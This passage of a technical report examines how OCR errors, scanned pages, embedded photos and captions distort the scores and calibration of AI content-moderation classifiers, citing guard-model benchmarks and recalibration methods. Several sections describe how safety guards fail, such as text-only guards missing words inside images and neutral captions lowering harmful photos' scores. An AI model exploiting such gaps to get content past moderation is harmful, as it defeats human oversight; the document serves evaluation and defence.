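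### What one wrong letter can do

Suppose OCR software gets 2% of characters wrong and the errors are independent. The chance that a six-letter word contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 0.11

So about 11% of six-letter words are damaged, and about 22% of twelve-letter words.

Suppose a text classifier is perfectly calibrated on typed passages. It gives 100 passages a score of 0.3, and 30 of them are harmful. It gives another 100 a score close to 1, and all of them are harmful, but each of these high scores depends on a single six-letter word. When the company receives the same 200 passages as scans, OCR errors garble that word in about 11 of the high-scoring passages, and suppose their scores fall to 0.3. Now 41 of the 111 passages scored 0.3 are harmful (37%), while the 89 that still score close to 1 are all harmful. In this example, high scores stay calibrated, but a score of 0.3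 understates the risk. At a threshold of 0.8, the company also misses 11 harmful passages that it would have caught as typed text.

This example is pessimistic because a classifier built on a language model can often recognise a word with one wrong letter. If errors were independent, a passage with three telling six-letter words would lose all three only about 0.15% of the time. But real errors tend to cluster, because a faint line or a coffee stain can damage every word in the key sentence.

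OCR errors can raise scores too. If the software drops the first letter of "skill", a harmless CV mentions "kill".

### How accurately do current systems read pages?

In *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recaptured each of 1,355 digital pages in five ways. They scanned a printed copy and took separate photos of the page bent, badly lit, at an angle and on a screen. The text error in the table is the number of single-character edits needed to correct a system's output, as a percentage of the length of the output or the true text, whichever is longer. The order error is a similar measure of how far the system mixed up the sequence of the parts of a page.

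| System | Text error, scan | Text error, angled photo | Order error, scan | Order error, angled photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 22.3 | 53.6 | 23.8 | 54.3 |
| PP-StructureV3 | 9.4 | 55.7 | 9.2 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.9 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 5.8 |

Marker and PP-StructureV3 are pipelines that work out the layout and read the text in separate steps. The other three are multimodal models, and an angled photo makes little difference to them. A company that still uses a pipeline could therefore have a tolerable error rate on office scans but a terrible one on customers' phone photos, even with the same classifier and threshold.

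The text errors aren't directly comparable with the 2% in the example, because they include all the text in any skipped paragraph. The researchers work at Baidu, which makes PaddleOCR-VL, so it isn't surprising that their model did best. Xiaomi's system has since scored 95.2 out of 100 overall on the same pages, about two points higher than PaddleOCR-VL, according to *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026). It scored 87.9 on a harder set of photographed documents with glare and blur.

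Reading the text of a scan in the wrong order, like splitting a document, can separate a quotation from the words that introduce it. Suppose a court record quotes a slur and is printed in two columns, and the software reads straight across both. "The witness stated that the defendant had said" might then run into an unrelated line about the date of the hearing, and the slur would appear several lines later with no sign that it is a quotation, even if every character is correct.

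Some text never reaches the classifier. *Hate Me Not* (2022), a study of hateful memes, attributes some of its classifier's errors to OCR that performed poorly on very small, blurred, vertical or diagonal text. Newer software is better, but scanned pages have plenty of such text in stamps, margin notes and sideways tables.

### Errors that look like normal text

Traditional OCR errors are often easy to recognize. In an old newspaper passage reproduced by Arnett and colleagues, "me" became "rae" and "husband" became "hushand". *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a small model, trained on about 1,000 documents with hand-labelled OCR errors, that marks the words most likely to be wrong. A company could use it to estimate a scan's error rate without knowing the true text, then check whether harm scores drift as the estimated rate rises.

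Multimodal models can make errors that are harder to notice. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared five of them with two traditional OCR systems on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. The multimodal models sometimes produced fluent text that wasn't on the page. When the researchers altered characters, every multimodal model's output differed more from the displayed text than either traditional system's did. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical documents from Uruguay, warns that models that rely on familiar language patterns can misread badly degraded pages.

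These documents are unusually difficult, and a modern business letter should cause far fewer problems. But the kind of error matters for harm scores. If a model replaces an illegible insult with a plausible polite word, the classifier receives a clean sentence and gives it a low score with high confidence, and nothing in the text suggests that anyone should check the scan.

### Measured effects on hate and toxicity scores

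*Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) is one of the few direct comparisons of hate classifiers on the same Facebook memes with the correct text and with text extracted by the OCR program Tesseract. The F1 of a text-only classifier fell from 0.408 to 0.320 with the Tesseract text. The F1 of three classifiers that used both text and image fell less, by 0.028 to 0.068, perhaps because they could still use the image.

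These classifiers were weak even with the correct text. About 37% of the memes were hateful, so flagging every meme would have given an F1 of 0.54, higher than any of the four scored. OCR has also improved a great deal since 2021. The comparison shows that OCR errors can matter, but not how much they would affect a company's classifier today. F1 is also calculated from verdicts, so the scores behind them may have changed more or less than the F1 suggests.

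The nearest evidence about the scores themselves comes from deliberate misspellings, which lowered the average toxicity score of one group of sentences from 0.55 to 0.33 in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019). Random OCR errors should distort scores less, since they aren't concentrated in the offensive words.

In the other direction, Arnett and colleagues found a toxicity score of 0.97 for a passage about French church bells and who donated one of them in 1753. OCR garbled the accents in the text, which is also in French and mostly in capital letters. The researchers suspect that all three factors contributed to the score, but a single example can't show how much each one did.

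Better transcription may not remove false alarms. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) tested text classifiers on automatic speech transcripts and on human-corrected versions. The corrections improved F1 only slightly and barely changed false alarms on harmless speech that mentioned social groups. If the same holds for scans, a company that upgrades its OCR would still have the false alarms its classifier raises on clean documents.

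### The same content as text and as an image

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven multimodal models the same tasks in up to five forms:

- Text: the model receives everything as ordinary text.
- Image: the model receives everything, including the instructions, as a picture.
- Mixed: the instructions are text and the content is a picture.
- One pass: the model receives the picture and a request to write out its text before solving the task.
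- Two passes: the model only transcribes the picture, and then receives its own transcript as a new text task.

The study measures the percentage of correct answers, not harm scores. The table gives this percentage for four of the models on school-level maths problems, which the researchers turned into images themselves, and on questions about scientific papers, for which they used the pages of the real PDFs.

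| Model | Maths, text | Maths, image | Maths, two passes | Papers, text | Papers, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 | 51.9 | 77.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 49.4 | 61.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 | 44.0 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 | 53.3 | 70.8 |

When maths questions were shown as images instead of text, Qwen3-VL's score fell by 63 percentage points and GPT-5.2's did not fall. On the papers, all the models did better with images. Sun and colleagues think this is because the models saw many real PDF pages in training, which would be good news for a company whose customers upload PDFs. But on questions about Wikipedia articles, where the images were screenshots of real pages, five of the six models did worse with images, by 3.5 to 14 points.

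Misreading explains little of the gap in maths. When Qwen3-VL transcribed the problem first and then solved it as text, its accuracy returned to 94.8%, so it could evidently read the words and numbers. Its answers were much shorter for images, averaging 32 characters compared with 617 for text, so it was mostly skipping the working. The researchers classified more than 5,000 errors, with GPT-5.2 proposing categories and people reviewing them. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of errors on images and 11.1% on text, while the shares for faulty reasoning and missing knowledge barely changed.

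Training a model on its own worked solutions from the text version, paired with images of the problems, largely closed the gap. It raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on images of maths problems from 30.7% to 92.7%. Transcribing the images in a separate step is less reliable, since it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the same problems by 28 points.

The choice of font also changed accuracy by up to 38 points, and a font that imitates handwriting lowered it the most. Misreading again wasn't the obvious cause. In a smaller test, two models misread only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words in this font, and they weren't significantly more likely to give wrong answers on items with more misread words. Real handwriting is less regular than a font and probably harder to read. Most models handled images at half the original resolution but got much worse below that.

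It isn't clear how much of this applies to moderation. A guard model that answers with a single word has no working to skip, so the largest gaps may not apply to it. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge are arguably a closer comparison, because they need less working than maths. On those questions, GPT-5.2 fell only from 92.3% to 90.9% with images, but InternVL3-8B fell from 59.8% to 33.9%. The gap might be larger for a guard model that reasons before its verdict, particularly on content whose harm isn't obvious.

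### Guard models that read images

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that a multimodal guard blocked harmful requests just as often when they came as images of text as when they came as plain text. Text-only guards blocked none of the image requests because they never received the words in the image. But a guard can reach the same verdict on both forms while giving them different scores. If it scores a message 0.99 as text and 0.85 as an image, it would block both at a threshold of 0.8 but only the text at 0.9.

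Some guards that accept images are not meant to judge the words in them. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of ShieldGemma 2, Google's guard for images, put harm that arises from the combination of a picture and its text outside the model's scope. The paper tested ShieldGemma 2 on 44 images in the sexual-content category of a public benchmark, chosen because the text carried most or all of the meaning that mattered for safety. The model caught 21 of the 25 unsafe images but also flagged 14 of the 19 safe ones, a precision of 60%. It may have been flagging most images of this kind regardless of their text.

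KidsNanny, a commercial child-safety product, uses OCR to extract text from an image, then passes the text and a list of detected objects to a language model, which never receives the image. In a test run by the company itself, the product caught all 25 unsafe images and wrongly flagged 8 of the 19 safe ones. Those 44 images are too few for firm conclusions, and most were presumably memes and screenshots, so the result is weak evidence about pages of dense text.

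Larger benchmarks also tend to leave such pages out. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) started from a huge collection of online images and removed those with very long text. That filter makes sense for finding memes, but it excludes the images that look most like scans.

### Calibration in document understanding

Researchers who build systems to answer questions about documents, or extract data from them, have thought about confidence for longer. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) noted that companies use confidence to decide which documents a person should check, but research in the field rarely reported it. DUDE therefore included expected calibration error (ECE) in its standard evaluation, along with a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

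The newest results suggest that a multimodal model's own confidence is still a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Jin, Wang and colleagues (*Perception, Layout, and Validation*, 2026) asked two recent models to extract fields such as amounts and dates from invoices and advertising order forms, and state their confidence in each. The AUC for using this confidence to tell correct values from wrong ones was between 0.55 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. Asking five times and counting how often the answers agreed was no better overall, because a model often repeated the same mistake every time.

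The OCBC bank researchers then trained a separate model to predict whether each value was correct from outside evidence. The evidence is whether the print is legible, whether OCR software reads the same value, whether the value is where that field usually appears, and whether it passes simple checks (e.g. net amount plus tax equals the total). This raised the AUC to at least 0.91. With a target of at most 10% errors among automatically approved fields, this method could approve 49% to 72% of all fields, compared with at most 7% using the models' own confidence.

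Moderation systems could also compare how OCR software and a multimodal model read a sentence, and place less trust in its harm score when the readings differ. Arithmetic can often show whether an invoice total is right, but there is no similar check for whether a passage is a threat.

The confidence also has to refer to the right unit. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that high confidence in each token doesn't carry over to a whole field or document. If OCR software is well calibrated, its errors are independent, and it is 99% sure of every word on a 300-word page, the chance that the whole page is correct is only about 5%. Most errors are harmless for moderation, so the company needs to know how likely it is that an error changed the harm score. OCR confidence doesn't measure that.

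Misperception also seems to produce the worst kind of error, a mistake made with high confidence. *VL-Calibration* (2026) examined a sample of answers from multimodal models and found that confident mistakes came mainly from models seeing things that weren't in the image or getting details wrong. The tasks were visual reasoning rather than moderation, but a guard that misreads a scan could plausibly give a wrong score with just as much confidence.

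No published study seems to compare severity scores for the same content as typed text and as a scan, with human ratings as the standard. Such a study wouldn't be complicated, because Cui and colleagues' method of printing and recapturing pages would work just as well on pages that people have already rated for severity. The words would stay the same, so any change in a classifier's average severity level would come from the scan, or from a different written scale for images if the service has one.

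## What does the score of an embedded photo mean?

The score of a photo in a document depends on how much of the page the classifier receives with it. A company can submit the photo alone, the whole page as an image, or the photo with nearby text. These scores rate different content, so a threshold that works for one can fail for the others even if every score is perfectly calibrated. Most published results for images are error rates on stand-alone pictures. The few calibration measurements cover probability scores, so applying them to photos in documents or to severity levels is an inference.

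### How document photos differ from test images

Researchers mostly test image classifiers on pictures from the web. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a common test set, has 10,000 human-labelled images from two online collections, one of real-world pictures and one of AI-generated ones. Even these two groups differ measurably in content, and neither looks much like the photos in an insurance claim or a scanned newspaper.

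Photos in documents are often small. A photo 5 cm wide on a page scanned at 200 dots per inch is about 390 pixels across. If the software shrinks the whole A4 page to a height of 1,000 pixels, the photo will be only about 170 pixels across. Many document photos are also greyscale, so blood becomes a dark patch that could as easily be oil. Cropping can remove a doctor's gloved hands or a reporter's press vest, which would have explained the scene.

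The biggest difference is probably the text around the photo. Suppose a customer uploads a page from a magazine article about a war. It has three pictures:

- a news photo of bodies in a street
- a small medical photograph of a wound, taken in a field hospital
- a portrait of a refugee, with a caption that compares her to an animal

The news photo is journalism here, but it wouldn't be if its caption celebrated the deaths. The wound photo would be abusive if someone sent it to the patient with a taunt. The portrait is harmful only because of its caption. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) gives a similar example, a picture of a protest that becomes harmful when a false caption says it shows a different event.

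### Three ways to score one page

| Submitted | Information lost | Likely result on this page |
|---|---|---|
| Each photo alone | Caption, article and other photos | High scores for the bodies and the wound, a low score for the portrait |
| Whole page as an image | Fine detail, and which part caused the score | One score for everything |
| Each photo with text | Any text and photos the company leaves out | Depends on which text goes with which photo |

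Scoring each photo alone is the simplest option and the closest to how researchers test classifiers, but it can't catch harm that arises from a combination. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image of a person standing on a rooftop and the sentence "I want to fly", which are alarming only together. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) studies sets of images that are harmful only as a group, and a page with several photos could contain such a set.

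Submitting the whole page keeps the layout, so a classifier can in principle tell which caption belongs to which photo. This matters because, according to *COMIC* (2026), harm in memes and text-heavy images often arises from layout, embedded text and context together. But the classifier has to find a small photo and read small print in the same image. It returns one score, so a reviewer can't tell whether the bodies or the insult caused it.

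Whole pages also cause false alarms. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents an NVIDIA guard model that accepts one image at a time. The model's training data included harmless documents and charts, yet forms, scanned pages and charts remained its main source of false alarms, perhaps because they resemble private records. Its false-alarm rate averaged 3.0% over three sets of harmless images, one of them documents. If the average weights the sets equally, the rate on documents was at most 9%, which could mean hundreds of false alarms a day for a company that receives thousands of harmless scans.

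Scoring a photo with its text loses the least information, provided the software pairs them correctly. If it pairs the insulting caption with the photo of the wound, both scores could be wrong. Some classifiers can't score photos and text together. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), for example, describes a model for single images that isn't designed for text and images in sequence.

### How much a sentence can change the score

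In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly compare scores for the same photos with and without text, which is rare. They paired each of 330 safe and 330 unsafe images from UnsafeBench with nine instructions for an image editor. They then scored the photos alone and the pairs with OpenAI's moderation model, using the highest score in any category. The table shows the averages.

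| Submitted | Safe photos | Unsafe photos |
|---|---|---|
| Photo alone | 0.001 | 0.326 |
| With a neutral instruction | 0.013 | 0.195 |
| With an instruction to make the photo safer | 0.017 | 0.219 |
| With a harmful instruction | 0.113 | 0.321 |

Adding a neutral instruction, such as a request to adjust the brightness, lowered the average score of the same unsafe photos by 40%. If a company had set a threshold of 0.25 using photos alone, a photo that scored 0.326 without the instruction would pass with it, because its score would fall to 0.195.

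Part of this drop may come from how the researchers chose the photos. They picked the unsafe photos that scored highest when submitted alone, and a group chosen for extreme results on one measure usually looks less extreme on another. Captions also differ from editing instructions, so the effect in a document could be larger or smaller.

In a finished product, the text can matter far more than the photo. Yang and colleagues sent the same pairs of photos and instructions to Google's Gemini image editor. With harmful instructions, it allowed 13.1% of the edits to safe photos and 12.7% of the edits to unsafe ones. With neutral instructions, it allowed 89.4% and 75.8%. These are decisions by a whole system rather than scores from a classifier, but they are a reason to check whether a bland caption can lower a harmful photo's score.

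### Why one threshold can't serve all three

Suppose 100 documents contain similar portraits, and five have captions insulting enough to break the company's rules. A classifier that receives only the portraits can't distinguish those five documents from the rest, so if it is perfectly calibrated, it gives all 100 a score of 0.05. A perfect classifier that also receives the captions gives the five documents a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0.

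Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated, but at a threshold of 0.8, the second flags all five insults and the first flags none. Lowering the first classifier's threshold to 0.05 would flag all 100 portraits. Adjusting its scores can't separate the insults from the other portraits, because the information needed to do that is in the captions.

A score for the whole page should be the chance that anything on the page is harmful. As with passages of text, that chance can be much higher than the highest single score. If each of three photos has an independent 30% chance of being harmful, the chance for the page is about 66%, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the page but none of its photos.

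The same problem affects severity levels. Raters who see only the portrait would give it level 0, while raters who also see the caption might give it a 4 or 5. A classifier that returns 0 matches the first group but is four or five levels too low for the second. Microsoft's scale adds a further mismatch because images without text get only even levels.

A company can find suitable thresholds by running all three procedures on the same labelled pages and choosing a threshold for each. Labellers should see each photo in context, because the company has to judge it in context. Recording where the harm is would also help. *SingGuard* (2026), an Ant Group paper presenting a guard model and a benchmark, labels its image-text pairs by whether the image, the text, both or only their combination is harmful. With such labels, a company could see whether photo-only scoring misses only harmful captions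 or also harmful photos.

### Error rates by type of image

*SingGuard* also compares guard models and general-purpose models on images without accompanying text. The table shows F1 scores for seven of these models. "Mixed" refers to UnsafeBench.

| Model | Mixed | Sexual | Hateful memes | Weapons | Crime scenes | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
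| Llama Guard 4 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| SingGuard-4B | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision, from Meta, had an F1 of 0.0025 on weapons and 0.1875 on violence. If it raised no false alarms, it caught about one weapon in 800 and one violent image in 10. It did fairly well on sexual images and crime scenes, so a company that tested it only on those would miss these failures. Meta built the model to check conversations about images, so a picture without a conversation may be an unusual input for it. It also failed almost completely on a set of harmful images in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*,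 with an F1 of 0.48 out of 100.

The better models don't have such gaps. SingGuard-4B scored at least 0.80 on every type and had the highest average, 0.914. GuardReasoner-VL averaged 0.857. The comparison may favour SingGuard because its developers trained it on other parts of some of the datasets used in the test.

No model exceeded 0.88 on hateful memes. *FVH-Bench* (2026) notes that this test set includes benign confounders, which are harmless memes that resemble hateful ones. To tell them apart, a model has to consider the words and the picture together, as it does for the portrait with the insulting caption. If half of the memes were hateful, flagging every one would give an F1 of 0.67, about what both Llama Guards and LlavaGuard achieved.

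Every model in the SingGuard paper did worse on UnsafeBench than on hateful memes, although the paper calls hateful memes the hardest type for all of them. One likely reason is that UnsafeBench's categories are unusually broad. They include politicians, protests and people with health problems, so the wound in the magazine could fall into an unsafe category even though few companies would want to block it.

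Results for the same model can also differ widely between tests. Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFEVISION* that LlavaGuard had an accuracy of zero on weapons and 0.21 on violence, compared with F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.99 in the SingGuard test. The two tests used different metrics, pictures and instructions, and perhaps different sizes of the model. Microsoft's Azure service had an accuracy of 0.88 on sexual images, 0.61 on violence and zero on weapons, cigarettes and gunmen. Xu and colleagues attribute such zeros to a lack of training on those types of content. A low score from a classifier like this doesn't indicate whether a photo shows a weapon.

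Images are harder than text for some classifiers, but not all. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 on harmful prompts of 62.8 for text and 38.8 for images. The larger version of the paper's own model scored 82.0 for text and 92.4 for images. That model had trained on data from four of the five image benchmarks, which probably raised its image score.

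None of these figures directly measures calibration, because accuracy and F1 depend only on verdicts. Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 would be about the same whether it scored every weapon 0.45 and every harmless photo 0.05, or scored all of them 0.01. A threshold of 0.4 would fix the problem in the first case, but no threshold would help in the second.

### Calibration of image and multimodal classifiers

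*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* provides the most useful comparison of text and images. Its label-only guard, ResponseGuard, was well calibrated overall. On text, it was right 84.7% of the time with an average confidence of 89.5%, so it was overconfident by 4.8 points. On items with images, its accuracy fell to 79.9%, but its average confidence also fell, to 83.5%, leaving a gap of 3.6 points.

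These figures are encouraging, but they compare confidence with accuracy, so they don't show that a harm score of 0.8 means the same thing for text and images. ResponseGuard's average precision fell from 81.7% on the text datasets to 67.7% on the image datasets, so about a third of its image flags were false alarms. The paper suggests that the part of the model that processes images passes on unclear information, but doesn't test this. The images also weren't photos from documents.

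Hateful memes produce much larger calibration errors. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models that explain a meme before classifying it. The smaller of their two base models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.525 without further training. A model that guessed at random with 100% confidence would have an average ECE of 0.50. Ordinary training on labelled examples lowered the error only to 0.486. The researchers then trained the model on a written policy and rewarded it for being confident when right and uncertain when wrong, which lowered the error to 0.232.

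The larger model's ECE fell from 0.301 to 0.160 with the same method, which is still too high for a company to treat a score as a probability. Mei and colleagues didn't run a text-only comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the error comes from the pictures.

The scores that Yang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's model look too low or about right, depending on which labels they are compared with. The average score over all 660 photos was 0.16, while UnsafeBench labels half of the photos unsafe. Read as probabilities, the scores would be 34 percentage points too low on average. But UnsafeBench includes categories such as spam and politics, which OpenAI's model doesn't check for. If only the unsafe photos in the violence, sexual and self-harm categories broke OpenAI's rules, 14% of the photos would be violations, and the average score would be about right. The researchers chose the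 photos by score, so neither comparison is a fair test of calibration. A fair test would need a random sample of photos and labels that follow OpenAI's policy.

### Compression, resizing and greyscale

Ordinary changes in image quality could alter a score even when the content and the surrounding text stay the same. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) studies the confidence that general-purpose models state when images have electronic noise, blur or JPEG compression. It describes JPEG compression as the most realistic of 15 kinds of image damage because JPEG files are so common. But these models weren't used as safety classifiers, and no published study seems to measure how the calibration of image safety classifiers changes with compression, resizing and conversion to greyscale.

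A photo's size and resolution on the page may affect its score. Very low resolution hurt the performance of most of the models that Sun and colleagues tested on pictures of text. *VModA* (2025), a system for moderating images, zooms in on parts of a picture because models can miss details. Zooming can enlarge a small photo on a page but can't restore detail the scanner didn't capture.

A company could make small, greyscale or heavily compressed copies of photos that people have already labelled, and check whether the scores change. If violent photos score 0.9 in colour and 0.7 in greyscale, a threshold of 0.8 would miss the greyscale copies. For a probability score, the original labels would usually still apply, unless the copy is too poor for a person to recognise the harm. For a severity level, they may not, because people may find a wound less graphic without colour. In that case the level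 should fall too, and raters would have to judge the greyscale copies again.

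## Can recalibration restore the meaning of the scores?

Recalibration can restore the meaning of a score in a new channel if the company labels items from that channel and the classifier still ranks them reasonably well. Recalibration can't move a harmful scan above a harmless one that scored higher. Some methods need no new labels, but they rely on assumptions that often don't hold for documents and scans. Almost all the evidence comes from probability scores on text or ordinary images, so applying it to severity levels, scans or photos in documents is an inference.

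### The same items in four forms

To measure how each channel affects the scores, the company needs to score the same content in every channel. It could prepare each passage in a set as typed text, a digital document, a scan of the printed page and a phone photo of that page. The same people would rate every item against one written scale without seeing the classifier's scores. Pictures such as a photo of a wound have no typed version, so they need a separate set made up of the original file, a PDF page containing the picture and a scan of that page.

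The number of items depends on how precisely the company wants to know its miss rate. If it expects to miss a share m of harmful items and wants a margin of error d with 95% confidence, the number of harmful items it needs is about:

n = 1.96² × m(1 − m) / d²

Estimating a miss rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 138 harmful items in each harm category (1.96² × 0.09 / 0.0025).

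Using the same items in every channel also makes comparisons between channels more precise. Suppose the classifier misses 14 of the 138 items as typed text and 28 as scans, a difference of about 10 points. If the company had used two unrelated sets of 138 items, the margin of error on that difference would be about 8 points. Using the same items reduces it to about 6 points if 16 items are missed only as scans and 2 only as text.

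A matched set isolates the effect of the channel, but the company chose the passages, and they may be very different from the contracts and medical letters that customers send. So the company also needs a sample of real uploads.

### Finding rare harm in real uploads

If 0.5% of uploaded pages are harmful, the company would have to read about 27,600 random pages to find 138 harmful ones. It could read far fewer if it sampled by score, taking a large share of the high-scoring pages and a small share of the rest. It would then weight each page it read by the number of uploaded pages that page represents. The table shows how this might work for 100,000 uploaded pages.

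| Score | Pages | Pages read | Each represents | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or above | 900 | 300 | 3 | 150 | 450 |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 2,100 | 300 | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| Below 0.1 | 97,000 | 970 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The staff read 1,570 pages and estimate that 492 of the 100,000 are harmful, or about 0.5%. Without the weights, they would have estimated about 10%, because 156 of the pages they read were harmful.

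At a threshold of 0.8, the estimated miss rate is 42 out of 492, or 8.5%, but it could change greatly with one finding in the lowest group. If the staff had found a single harmful page there, it would have counted for 100 pages and raised the miss rate to 24%. Finding none among 970 is still compatible with about 0.3% of the group being harmful, or roughly 300 pages, which would raise the miss rate to 43%. Sampling by score is therefore a good way to check what high and middling scores mean, but a poor way to find harmful items that score near zero, as many of the attacks in Biswas's study did. The matched set helps with these items because it starts from material that people already know to be harmful.

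Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, used this kind of sampling to calibrate Perspective on comments about news stories. They had crowd workers label about 1,150 comments from each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and fitted a separate calibration curve for each platform. On all three, fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic, but the share was higher on YouTube than on the other two. These were all short comments about the same news stories, so calibration could easily differ more between chat messages and scanned contracts.

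### Three ways to adjust a probability score

With labelled items from a channel, the company can fit a function that turns each score p into a corrected score q. Two of the common methods work with the log-odds of the score:

z = log(p / (1 − p))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single constant, the temperature T:

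q = σ(z / T)

With a temperature of T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.19, while 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T. This suits a classifier that is too confident in both directions, but not one whose harm scores are all too high. In a channel where harm is rare, raising thousands of scores from 0.05 to 0.19 would probably make calibration worse.

Platt scaling has a second constant, which can shift all the scores up or down:

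q = σ(az + b)

With a = 1 and b = −1, scores of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 become 0.87, 0.27 and 0.02. For both methods, the company chooses the constants that minimise the same kind of −log penalty that developers use to train guard models.

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It looks for a function f that never falls as the score rises and that minimises the squared error:

Σ (f(p_i) − y_i)²

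Here y_i is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the company labels equal numbers of items with scores near 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and finds that 30%, 20% and 60% of them are harmful. The second group has higher scores than the first but fewer harmful items, so isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives both a score of 0.25. The third group gets 0.6. Because the method is so flexible, a few unusual items can distort the result when labels are scarce.

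Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, the simplest method, often worked best. For an image classifier with 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. On a set of news articles, ECE fell from 8.0% to 4.1% with temperature scaling and to 5.5% with isotonic regression.

They assumed, however, that the data for fitting and testing came from the same distribution. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) measured calibration in a case where the distributions differed. A digit classifier calibrated on two image collections had an ECE of 1.5% on images from those collections and 16.2% on a third. One of the first two collections contains photographed house numbers and the third contains handwritten digits, so a change in how the same ten digits looked undid most of the calibration.

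### Why the wrong order stays wrong

Suppose a harmless crime report scores 0.9 and a threatening letter with OCR errors scores 0.4. Any recalibration function that rises with the score will keep the report's score above the letter's, so no threshold can flag the letter without also flagging the report.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves more generally that recalibrating scores with a strictly increasing function does not change AUC, because AUC depends only on which of two items scores higher. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change AUC slightly, but it never reverses the order of two items.

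Within one channel, then, the company can get the same decisions by moving its threshold as by recalibrating. Recalibration is useful in practice for comparing channels, because a separate curve for each channel can correct the order between channels, though not the order within them. Suppose a chat message scores 0.7 and a scan scores 0.6, and the fitted curves turn these into 0.4 and 0.5. The scan now comes first in a shared review queue.

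The company also has to choose its threshold again after recalibration. Afrin and Shihab studied language models that judge whether answers are correct, which is a different task from moderation. They accepted an answer if the model's confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty per decision rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

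### A severity table for each channel

These formulas don't apply directly to severity levels, because Afrin and Shihab restrict their theory to yes/no outcomes and note that ordered scores need a different standard for calibration. The simplest option is a table for each channel that shows the average human rating of items at each returned level. The numbers below are invented for illustration and include only even levels because Microsoft's service returns no others for image-only inputs.

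| Returned level | Typed text | Digital document | Scan | Photo of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.1 |

A company that wants to block content with an average human rating of 4 or more would block typed text at level 4 but digital documents only at level 6. Human raters might score documents below the classifier's levels because many documents quote abuse.

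In the scan column, the average rating of 0.9 at level 0 could mean that people rate nearly all of those scans 0 or 1. It could also mean that 85 out of 100 are harmless and 15 are level 6, with the crucial words lost in OCR. Replacing level 0 with 0.9 would be useless in the second case. The company should therefore also record, for each level the classifier returns, the share of items that people rate at or above the company's threshold.

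The averages also depend on the mix of items in the test. Suppose the classifier returns level 2 for 90% of scans that people rate 2 and for 10% of scans that they rate 6. If the test has equal numbers of both, the average rating at returned level 2 is 2.4, as in the table. If real uploads contain only one scan rated 6 for every 100 rated 2, the average is 2.0. A test set with extra severe items therefore needs weights, just as a sample chosen by score does.

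Filling this table with 50 items per cell would take 800 items per harm category. If the human ratings within a cell have a standard deviation of 1.5 levels, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.4 levels. That is precise enough to show the gap in the document column, but not to distinguish 4.0 from 4.2.

### Correcting for a different rate of harm

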